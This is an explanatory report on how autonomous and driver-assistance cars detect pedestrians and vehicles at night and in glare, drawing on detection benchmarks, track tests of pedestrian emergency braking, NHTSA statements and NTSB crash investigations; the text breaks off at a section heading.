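In the same nuScenes test, a detector that combined cameras with radar scored 43.5 at night, compared with 13.4 for the camera-only detector. Its average position error was 0.47 metres, compared with 0.79. Both were trained only on daytime data. They also differed in design, so the gap in scores can't be attributed entirely to radar, but it is much larger than any gain from image enhancement. Enhancing the images as well raised the combined detector's score further, to 48.5.

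Each sensor measures something different and has its own weaknesses.

| Sensor | In darkness | In glare | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Works as by day | Works normally | Coarse outlines; weak echoes from people |
| Lidar | Works, because it supplies its own light | Headlamps matter little; direct sun adds noise | Few points on distant or low objects; trouble in fog and spray |
| Thermal camera | People stand out from cool surroundings | Headlamps matter little | No direct measure of distance; less contrast in warm surroundings |

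The lidar on Wang's test car has 128 channels covering 40 degrees vertically. If they are evenly spaced, about 14 scan lines cross a standing adult at 22 metres, but only three at 100 metres. Two or three would cross a person lying across the road at 22 metres, assuming the body is 30 centimetres high. Lidar therefore compensates well for darkness at short range, but less well for unusual posture.

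Lidar may help more with large objects in strange poses. An overturned lorry reflects laser pulses whether or not a network recognises it, and the car only has to detect that something solid is blocking the lane.

Thermal cameras also can't sit behind the windscreen with the other cameras, because glass blocks the infrared wavelengths they use.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Tesla's cars drive using only cameras. Wang and colleagues attribute such designs to cost, since cameras are much cheaper than lidar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a safety reason on X in August 2025, writing that lidar and radar make a car less safe because the software has to choose which reading to use when theirs conflict with the cameras'. On an earnings call that April, he said that Tesla's software reads the sensor's photon counts directly instead of a processed picture, so the sun does not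 blind it.

Waymo takes the opposite view. In August 2024 it announced a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, whose overlapping fields of view are intended to work by day and night and in a range of weather.

Musk is right that more inputs don't automatically give better results. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, a third input did not reliably help, and every method got worse when an input was damaged or missing. But those tests didn't involve driving, and the third input for video tasks was often optical flow, which software calculates from the video, whereas radar and lidar make new measurements. Removing radar and lidar ends the disagreement between sensors but doesn't correct the camera's errors.

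Reading photon counts directly could preserve detail that image processing discards, such as the faint contrast of a dark coat, but it can't recover detail where pixels are saturated or no light reached the lens.

This matters more at higher speeds. On a slippery road, a car needs 22 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 60 metres from 60 km/h. If the road is unlit, the camera collects only about a fiftieth as much headlamp light from a pedestrian at 60 metres as from one at 22 metres. The case for using cameras alone is therefore stronger on slow, well-lit streets than on fast, dark roads, where better training can do least to make up for the missing light.

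## When does a missed detection lead to a collision?

A detector can miss a pedestrian in one frame without affecting how the car drives. The next frame arrives a tenth of a second later, a tracker may already be following her, and another sensor may pick her up. The car may be slowing down for some other reason. A miss becomes dangerous when it lasts until the car no longer has room to stop.

### One frame or every frame

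Suppose a detector misses 30 per cent of pedestrians in any single frame, and a car has ten frames, or one second of video, in which to find one. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of missing her every time is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of pedestrians are invisible in all ten frames for a shared reason, such as dark clothing on an unlit road, and that the detector misses the others in 26.3 per cent of frames. The average miss rate is still 30 per cent, but the chance of missing a pedestrian every time is

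0.05 + 0.95 × 0.263¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent, which is more than 8,000 times as high. A test on single frames would give both detectors the same score. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several frames, sensors or safeguards at once.

Most real misses probably fall between these extremes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) models them as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame. If r is the chance that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next, and the overall miss rate is 30 per cent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.3 × r⁹. That is 6 in a million if r is 0.3, 0.3 per cent if r is 0.6, and 12 per cent if r is 0.9. Darkness and unusual poses should both make r high.

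The calculation also assumes that a single detection is enough. Planners often wait for more, to avoid braking for false alarms. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a simulated car whose planner received only objects that had been tracked for four frames in a row. If that means the detector must detect an object four times in a row, one that misses it independently in each frame with a probability of 30 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of never doing so in ten frames, and a 10 per cent chance in twenty.

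Trackers tolerate more misses once they have found an object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and had a 30 per cent chance of occurring, the probability of any given run of 14 would be about one in 20 million, so a crash of this kind would almost certainly have a persistent cause.

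Trackers that treat misses as independent can underestimate the chance that a vehicle is still there. In an example from *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019), a lidar detector lost a vehicle for three frames, probably because it was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker that assumed independent misses, each with a 5 per cent chance, would calculate only an 11 per cent chance that the vehicle was still there, compared with 87.5 per cent if it allowed for misses that persist.

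Dropping an object too early delays the car's response even if the detector finds the object again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway. When the lead vehicle vanished from the perception system's output for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the car crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs.

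### Two sensors

The same arithmetic applies to sensors. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person 1 per cent of the time. If each misses a share p, and their misses have a correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two detectors each have a 10 per cent chance of missing an object (p) and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.6, the chance that both miss it is 6.4 per cent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured correlations close to 0.6 between the errors of image classifiers, even when the networks had different designs and training data. They used small academic datasets, such as handwritten characters, and the correlation fell when they gave the networks different views of an object to imitate different sensors.

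Real sensors are also less independent than one might hope. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same street scenes and recorded which objects each found. The table gives the percentage of objects missed at each distance. The last column is the product of the two detectors' miss rates.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
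|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 47.9 |

Across all distances, both detectors missed the same 37.1 per cent of pedestrians, compared with 29.4 per cent if their misses had been independent. Within 10 metres, adding a second sensor cut the lidar's misses by two thirds, but it would have cut them by more than four fifths if the misses had been independent. One likely reason for the overlap is that a parked van can hide a person from both sensors.

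These miss rates are too high to use for predicting a car's behaviour, because Cao and colleagues also counted an object as missed when the detector found it but placed its box badly.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently when sunlight blinds a camera and leaves the radar working. That assumption is poor for calibration faults, where each sensor seems to work but their measurements no longer line up. Shared software is another possible common cause of failure, because a single network that interprets the data from every sensor could miss a person in an unfamiliar posture even if each sensor recorded her clearly.

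### How far ahead must a car detect someone?

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a good road. The last column of the table shows the total if the car can brake only half as hard, for example because the road is slippery.

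| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance at 8 m/s² | Total | Total at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 5.6 m | 7.8 m | 13.4 m | 21.2 m |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 10.1 m | 25.3 m | 35.4 m | 60.6 m |

Suppose a detector can first detect a pedestrian at 40 metres. At 25 mph on a good road, the car has 26.6 metres more than it needs to stop, which gives the detector about 23 frames to detect her. At 45 mph it has 4.6 metres, or two frames. If the detector has a 30 per cent chance of missing her in each frame, and the misses are independent, it has a 9 per cent chance of missing her in both. At 45 mph on the slippery road, the car could not stop in time even if the detector found her immediately.

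Detecting a pedestrian a few metres later makes a large difference to the impact speed. If the car doing 45 mph detects her at 30 metres instead of 35.4, it hits her at 21 mph. If it detects her at 20 metres, it hits her at 35 mph.

*CARE* (2026) reports a simulation in which a pedestrian ran out from behind a parked vehicle. The car's lidar could use only a tenth of its normal measurements, so the car had to select which areas to measure. When camera images guided that selection, the car detected the pedestrian at about 15 metres and braked in every run. When past readings guided it, the car detected the pedestrian at 11.9 metres and braked in three of five runs. The car didn't hit anyone in either case.

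The share of frames with a detection is a poor guide to whether the car will hit something. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulated a standard European test in which a child runs out from behind an obstruction. The car detected the child only 14 per cent of the time, presumably because the child was hidden for most of the approach, but it avoided a collision in 66 per cent of runs.

### Which misses change the car's plan?

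A miss can lead to a collision only if the missed object matters to the car. Oboril and colleagues express this as

λ = λₚ × p_S

where λ is the collision rate, λₚ is the rate of perception errors and p_S is the probability of being in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. Multiplying the two assumes that they are independent. Darkness may break that assumption by making misses more common and, on some roads, making dangerous encounters more common too. The model can allow for this by using separate rates for different speeds, roads and times of day.

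Average precision ignores this question, because it counts a missed person behind the car the same as one in front. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measuring how far the planned positions differ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

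where p(x) is the probability of each planned position given the true objects, and q(x) is the same given the detections. Suppose the planner would stop with a probability of 90 per cent if it knew about a pedestrian, and 5 per cent if it didn't. Missing her then gives a score of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. If she is behind the car and the plan stays the same, the score is zero.

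Later metrics are variations on this idea. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights each error by how sensitive the car's plan is to the road user involved. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures how much an error changes the planner's expected utility, so it can reveal errors that leave the car's final path unchanged.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake if it noticed the object at that moment and began braking 0.3 seconds later. For someone standing in front of a car doing 25 mph, the required deceleration is 1.7 m/s² at 40 metres, 3.8 at 20 metres and 7.2 at 12 metres, so the same miss becomes more serious the longer it lasts.

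On two sets of recorded drives, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. Even a long miss could be fairly harmless. One detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the required braking never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding errors worth investigating, but say the metrics can't replace closed-loop tests, in which the system's outputs move the car and so change the images it receives next.

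Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, ran such a test with a braking controller on 155 simulated routes, three times each. With a low-resolution detector, the car missed an average of 0.44 required braking episodes per run and had a preventable collision in 1.5 per cent of runs. That is roughly 29 missed episodes per preventable collision.

They then added hypothetical objects to the planner's input to find where an unseen object would change the car's action, and examined those parts of the image at higher resolution. Missed braking episodes fell to 0.28 per run and preventable collisions to 0.4 per cent. Collisions fell from about seven runs to two, so the improvement in missed braking is the more reliable result.

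### Do better detection scores mean better driving?

Missed detections lead to collisions in some settings. Schreier and colleagues put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and drove it along 36 busy urban routes. The table shows the absolute value of the correlation between each test score and the driving results. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

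| Test score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The nuScenes score combines a form of average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.96. Measuring the change in the planned path worked less well than ordinary detection scores. This is a reason not to rely on planning-aware metrics alone, although Schreier and colleagues did not test the Kullback–Leibler version.

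These correlations show that detection scores can rank detectors used in the same car. They don't give a collision rate for a particular score, and another planner might depend on different information. The detectors were also trained on data from the same simulator, so the experiment provides little evidence about new lighting or poses.

Good detection is not enough for safe driving, either. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined paths that four planners proposed on recorded drives. In 71 to 85 per cent of the cases where the proposed path would have hit something, the planner had detected the object.

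Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In 24 simulated scenes, the vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed down somewhat but still hit the vehicle in 13 of them. In a separate set of simulated scenes, a simple decoder applied to the model's internal data detected almost perfectly whether there was an obstacle ahead.

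The model's planned speed depended mostly on how fast the car had been going. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. When Cercola and colleagues gave the path generator the exact position of the stopped vehicle and pushed it away from paths that would hit the vehicle, the collisions in those 24 scenes disappeared. A better detector alone would probably not have prevented those collisions.

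### Driving in new conditions

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested how much changes in the surroundings affect a simulated car's driving. They used small networks that steer directly from camera images, with no separate detector. The simulator redraws recorded drives from the car's current position. They changed up to three of five factors at once: scene, season, weather, time of day and other traffic. A run counted as a success if the car drove for 200 steps, just under seven seconds, without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road.

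| Change from training conditions | Average fall in success (%) |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9 |
| Cars to animals | 10.3 |
| Day to night | 31.0 |
| Rural to urban | 31.2 |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 28.6 |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81.0 |

The effects were not additive. Moving to a city and switching to night together was slightly less harmful than either change alone, while combining night with a new season was far worse. Testing each condition separately could therefore miss dangerous combinations.

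Large pretrained encoders raised the success rate considerably. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded in 63 per cent of runs after one change and 49 per cent after three. With features from BLIP-2, a model pretrained on images and text, those rates rose to 89 and 90 per cent. But BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per image, which is more time than the car in the earlier example has to find the woman in the dark coat. Features from DINO, another pretrained encoder, gave an average success rate of 84 per cent and took about 40 milliseconds.

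Giving the transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered its average success from 57 to 49 per cent. This is weak evidence against using several frames, because even in the training conditions the 16-frame version succeeded in only 61 per cent of runs, while the single-frame version succeeded in every run.

Some results suggest that the recorded drives differed in more than the five factors. The BLIP-2 version, trained on rural summer days, succeeded in 61 per cent of city runs by day and 85 per cent at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may make edges clearer, but the daytime recordings may instead have contained harder roads.

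Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, avoided this problem by changing only the appearance of each scene. They used an image generator to redraw each of 2,304 recorded scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, snow, dusk and motion blur, while keeping the road and traffic almost the same. They tested three planners on five of the styles, first with their ordinary encoders and then with DINOv3, a large pretrained encoder left unchanged. They scored the planners from 0 to 100, combining progress and comfort with penalties for collisions, leaving the road and similar errors.

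| Planner | Ordinary encoder, original images | Ordinary encoder, new styles | DINOv3, original images | DINOv3, new styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 87.2 |

The ordinary planners' scores fell by 5.8 to 10.1 per cent. Since the roads were nearly identical, the change in appearance must explain most of the loss. The overall scores make the safety problem look smaller than it was. On the collision part of the score, the ordinary planners' shortfall from a perfect 100 more than doubled. LTF's, for example, rose from 2.2 to 5.3 points. With DINOv3, no planner's shortfall grew by more than 0.6 points.

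The LTF planner's score fell by 7.5 per cent in the new styles when Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller DINOv3 encoder along with it, but by only 2.2 per cent when they kept the encoder unchanged.

None of the ten styles was full night, and the generator was meant to keep every object recognisable, so the test provides little evidence about lost signal. The test also did not use the planned paths to steer a car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) still gives some reason to trust this kind of score. Across eight driving methods, an earlier version of the score had a correlation of 0.90 with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's path had no significant correlation with those results.

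Bench2Drive is an imperfect measure of safety. *Safe2Drive* (2026) reports that models with high Bench2Drive scores still drove unsafely in common situations and sometimes collided without meaningful braking. Its cases include a child crossing the road on a stormy night, but also cars that failed to stop for clearly visible signals in daylight.

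## How do whole cars perform in night-time pedestrian tests?

The best evidence on cars that people can buy comes from test tracks. Researchers drive at a dummy in the dark and record whether pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) prevents a collision. In 2019, four popular models hit the dummy in every night-time run. Their successors avoid it in more than half of runs, but results vary greatly between models.

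### How a track test works

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring organisation AAA, for example, uses a dummy built like an average man, 1.8 metres tall, with moving limbs. The dummy stands on a low robotic platform that tracks the car by satellite positioning and times its crossing so that the two will meet.

The car travels at 40 km/h (25 mph) on a straight, dry road with its headlamps on low beam and no street lighting. The dummy starts 4 metres to the side of the car's path and crosses at a walking pace of 5 km/h. If it speeds up evenly over the first metre, it takes 3.6 seconds to reach the middle of the path, so the car is 40 metres away when the dummy sets off.

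A driver holds the accelerator steady until the car gives a collision warning, then releases the pedal within half a second and does not brake or steer. The team repeats the run if the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h, or if the car or dummy strays too far from its path. Each car makes at least five valid runs in each condition.

### From 0 to 60 per cent

In 2019, AAA tested a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 in four night-time runs each. None gave a warning or braked in any of the 16 runs. In 2025, AAA tested newer versions of the same models, and they avoided a pedestrian dummy in 12 of 20 runs. The table shows the 2025 results. The warning distances are averages for the dummy in ordinary clothing, over only the runs in which the car gave a warning.

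| Car | Avoided by day | Avoided at night | Warning distance by day | Warning distance at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 18.0 m | 9.5 m |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 22.0 m | 22.3 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 18.5 m | 10.8 m |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 25.2 m | 25.5 m |

All four models improved on their predecessors, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But the cars used their own headlamps, so it could come from better lamps, cameras or software.

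The 60 per cent figure understates the improvement in one respect, because it counts a low-speed collision as a failure. In five of the eight collisions, the car braked before it hit the dummy, and the impact speeds ranged from 11 to 35 km/h. If an avoided collision counts as zero, the average impact speed fell from 39 km/h in 2019 to 11 km/h in 2025.

Five runs are too few to establish that a car is reliable. A car that hit the dummy 45 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of avoiding it in all five runs, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The Camry also avoided the dummy in five more night-time runs with different clothing. Ten runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

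### Late warnings and late braking

Darkness roughly halved the distance at which the Accord and the Malibu gave a warning, and in three runs they gave none. It made almost no difference to the Camry or the Tesla. So at this speed and range, some cars' sensors could still detect the dummy in the dark.

Whether the Accord hit the dummy depended on a difference of a few metres in where it started braking. A car braking at 1 g, about as hard as these cars managed, needs 6.3 metres to stop from 40 km/h, plus a little more while the brakes build up force. The Accord stopped with 1.1 metres to spare when it braked 8.9 metres from the dummy, but hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h when it braked 5.9 metres away.

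At least one collision had a cause other than late detection. The Malibu braked at almost the same distance in two night-time runs, 8.8 and 8.9 metres. In one it braked at up to 1.03 g and stopped in time, but in the other it reached only 0.69 g and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. The system could have lost track of the dummy and eased off the brakes, or the braking logic could have been faulty.

The Tesla is the clearest case of a car that detected the dummy but braked late or not at all. By day it gave the earliest warnings of the four cars but never applied its automatic brakes for the dummy in ordinary clothing. It slowed only because an electric car's motor acts as a generator when the driver lifts off the accelerator. At the resulting deceleration of about 0.2 g, a car needs some 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but the warnings came at 24 to 27 metres. In the three runs without a collision,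 the Tesla probably slowed enough for the dummy to walk clear and passed just behind it. The smallest gaps were 14 to 22 centimetres.

At night the Tesla applied its brakes at an average of only 3.2 metres from the dummy, when it had already slowed to about 31 km/h. It could not have stopped in that distance from 40 km/h, so its good night-time score depended partly on the driver's response to the warning, unless the system would have braked sooner for a driver who kept a foot on the accelerator.

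PAEB commonly delays braking in this way because braking hard for a pedestrian who is about to stop at the kerb would be a hazard. The Camry warned its driver about 0.8 seconds before it braked. A driverless car has no driver to warn and could start slowing as soon as it detected someone. The distance at which PAEB brakes is therefore a poor measure of its detector's range, and the distance at which it warns the driver is a better one.

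### High-visibility clothing

AAA repeated the runs with the dummy in the fluorescent shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. The clothes have retroreflective strips, which send headlamp light straight back towards the car and so look very bright to its driver.

By day, all four cars, including the Tesla, braked for the dummy in every run with the clothing. They avoided hitting it in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 18 in ordinary clothing. At night, the clothing raised the total number of avoided collisions only from 12 to 13, but its effect differed by car. The Malibu improved from one to three and the Tesla from four to five, while the Camry stayed at five. The Accord fell from two to zero, giving no warning and hitting the dummy at full speed without braking in all five runs.

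The Accord's result is not conclusive by itself. The car responded in three of the five night-time runs in which the dummy wore ordinary clothing, and in none of the other five. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothing group about one time in 12. A separate study found the same weakness in another Honda, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

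That study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. As in the other study, an adult dummy crossed in front of a car doing 25 mph. Kidd and Spivey varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Light towers supplied an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and federal guidance recommends 20.

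The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The strips highlight a walking person's movements, which helps human drivers recognise a pedestrian quickly. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the average percentage by which two of the cars cut their speed. All runs used low beams except those in the second row.

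| Clothing | CR-V, 0 lux | CR-V, 10 lux | CR-V, 20 lux | CX-5, 0 lux | CX-5, 10 lux | CX-5, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 9 | 39 | 30 | 31 | 84 |
| Black, high beams | 40 | – | – | 68 | – | – |
| White | 0 | 95 | 62 | 38 | 33 | 32 |
| Reflective jacket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Reflective strips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of trials and the CX-5 in 88 per cent. The Forester stopped in time in every trial but one, and in that one it cut its speed by 82 per cent. That collision was 2 per cent of its trials, which implies about 50 trials per car and roughly four for each combination of clothing and light. Small differences between cells in the table could be chance, but the row of zeros for reflective strips is less likely to be, because it covers about a dozen trials for each car.

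### Too little light or unfamiliar clothing?

Both cars slowed more for a pedestrian in black clothing when they used high beams or drove under 20 lux of street lighting. This could be because too little light was reaching the camera without them, or because a brighter scene looks more like the daytime images in a training set.

A shortage of light can't explain the results for reflective clothing, which sends back far more light than black cotton does. The reflective strips may be so bright that they saturate the camera or make it shorten its exposure, leaving the rest of the body too dark to see. Alternatively, the camera may record the scene well enough, but the detector may not have learned that a set of moving bright bars is a person. Kidd suggests that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors", but IIHS calls the reason unclear.

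Kidd and Spivey conclude that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms "too brittle" for the ways pedestrians can look at night. We would need the cameras' own images to tell which explanation is right. If an annotator could see the dummy's whole body in them, retraining might be enough. If the images showed only glowing strips, a detector could still learn to associate the strips with a person, but a camera with a wider brightness range would give it more detail to use.

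More light did not always help. With white clothing, the CR-V slowed more at 10 lux than at 20, and the CX-5 did slightly worse as the lighting improved. These results may be noise because there were so few trials, but a car that passes in near-darkness might still fail under street lamps.

### Is the failure inherent?

The Forester was tested with the same dummy, clothing and lighting as the CR-V and the CX-5, and it stopped. The Camry also stopped in tests that the Accord and the Malibu often failed. Darkness therefore did not make the worse cars' failures unavoidable, at least at 25 mph with an adult crossing an empty road, since some 2023 production cars could already handle this case.

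The Tesla, which used only cameras, avoided the dummy in nine of ten night-time runs across the two outfits. In the dispute over cameras and lidar, this supports the view that cameras can be enough at low speed, but it is weak evidence about fast, dark roads, where far less headlamp light reaches the camera in time.

The good results may also come with unnecessary braking, which these tests did not measure. Every run contained a pedestrian and the researchers did not count false alarms, so a car that braked for every shadow would get a perfect score. The Forester may have a better detector, or it may use a lower confidence threshold and brake unnecessarily more often. Runs past a parked bicycle, a roadside sign or a patch of shade would help to distinguish between these explanations.

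The differences between cars also make it hard to predict how an untested car will perform. Even a good rating did not reliably predict performance. In an earlier IIHS night-time evaluation, which used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, the Forester earned the top grade, "superior", and the CR-V earned "advanced". Despite that grade, the CR-V did not perform well when the dummy wore reflective clothing, and on low beams without street lighting it did not slow for a dummy in black.

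### What a simple crossing leaves out

The two studies together tested seven cars from six manufacturers. Before the 2025 tests, dealers calibrated the sensors on every car except the Tesla, which its manufacturer said did not need calibration. The results describe cars in good condition on a dry road, without the dirty windscreens, rain and oncoming headlamps that drivers encounter at night.

Both studies used only an adult dummy, which crossed the road in a straight line, upright and with moving legs. It never crouched, fell, lay down or used a wheelchair. The tests therefore provide evidence about lighting and clothing but almost none about posture, and a car that stops for this dummy every time could still miss a person lying across the lane.

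No parked vehicle hid the dummy, and it began moving when the car was still 40 metres away. A car would have much less time to react to someone stepping out from behind a van. But the tests were harder than some real journeys, since many drivers would use high beams on an unlit road.

All seven cars are driver-assistance vehicles, so an attentive driver might have avoided many of these collisions. The results cannot be converted into a collision rate for driverless taxis, which have different sensors and software.

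### Crashes on dark roads

Crash data can show whether PAEB helps in ordinary traffic. IIHS says its past research found that PAEB reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27 per cent but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Kidd and Spivey cite a 2022 study by Cicchino that similarly found PAEB lowered the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by day but not at night.

An overall reduction of 27 per cent with no effect on dark roads means that the reduction on other roads was larger. If a quarter of pedestrian crashes happened on dark roads (an invented share), the reduction on all other roads would have to be 27/0.75, or 36 per cent.

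PAEB probably reduces deaths by less than the overall figure suggests, because most pedestrian deaths happen at night. AAA cites preliminary state data for 2023, which estimate that 7,318 pedestrians died on American roads, about 77 per cent of them (around 5,600 people) at night. Some of those killed at night were on lit streets, where PAEB may do better, so the two sets of figures can't be combined to estimate the number of lives saved.

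The crash findings agree with the 2019 track tests, in which no car responded at night. But the crash study was published in 2022, so it doesn't cover 2025 models. Newer cars' better track results give some reason to expect fewer night-time crashes, though probably not on fast roads.

### The federal tests of 2025 models

The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has also tested newer cars through its New Car Assessment Program, which rates vehicles for buyers. In December 2024 it decided to add pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) to the programme from model year 2026, but it later postponed the change by one model year (NHTSA, 2025). Its tests of 2025 models are therefore preliminary.

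In a one-sentence summary in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 24, 2026), NHTSA describes current automatic braking systems as having trouble "consistently avoiding contact in high-speed and low-light scenarios". The announcement doesn't give the number of vehicles, the number of runs or the pass rates, and it doesn't separate braking for pedestrians from braking for other vehicles, so the low-light problem could be mild or severe.

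Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, said in the announcement that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". This is compatible with the large improvement since 2019 that AAA found, because a car can improve greatly at 25 mph and still fail at higher speeds. However, the agency used the results to justify a proposed two-year delay to its braking rule, and outsiders can't check how strongly the results support the delay without seeing the figures.

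An average pass rate would not be enough for this, given how widely the three cars in the clothing study differed.

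## What do crashes and driving records show?

Track tests measure how a car handles one planned situation, while crash investigations examine unplanned ones. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct each sensor's output second by second. In two fatal crashes, in 2016 and 2018, other faults explain more than lighting does, although both look at first like failures caused by light.

### A white trailer against a bright sky

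On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Alcorn and colleagues mentioned this crash in their introduction. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, Tesla said that neither the software nor the driver saw the trailer's white side against "a brightly lit sky".

The official account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The truck was turning left across a divided highway, and the Tesla was traveling at 74 mph. The car's data contain no sign that its software identified the truck. The car gave no warning and did not brake.

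The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told investigators that glare was not a problem, so the sun probably didn't dazzle the camera. Tesla's explanation, low contrast, is still possible. A sun behind the car would light the side of the trailer facing the car, so a white trailer may have looked about as bright as the sky. The camera's pictures could have shown whether it did, but investigators recovered only pictures from an unrelated event.

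A simpler explanation is that Tesla had designed its automatic braking for vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane, not for vehicles crossing its path. The Model S might well have hit the trailer even under a grey sky. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed said that its braking systems up to model year 2016 were meant for crossing traffic. When NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to a crossing vehicle.

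A later crash supports this. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (NTSB, 2020) describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot struck a semitrailer that was also crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB puts the time at 6:17 a.m., about 25 minutes before sunrise, so the sky can't have been very bright.

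Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, and the driver in the Williston crash had time to act, since he and the truck driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for so long.

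### The pedestrian in Tempe

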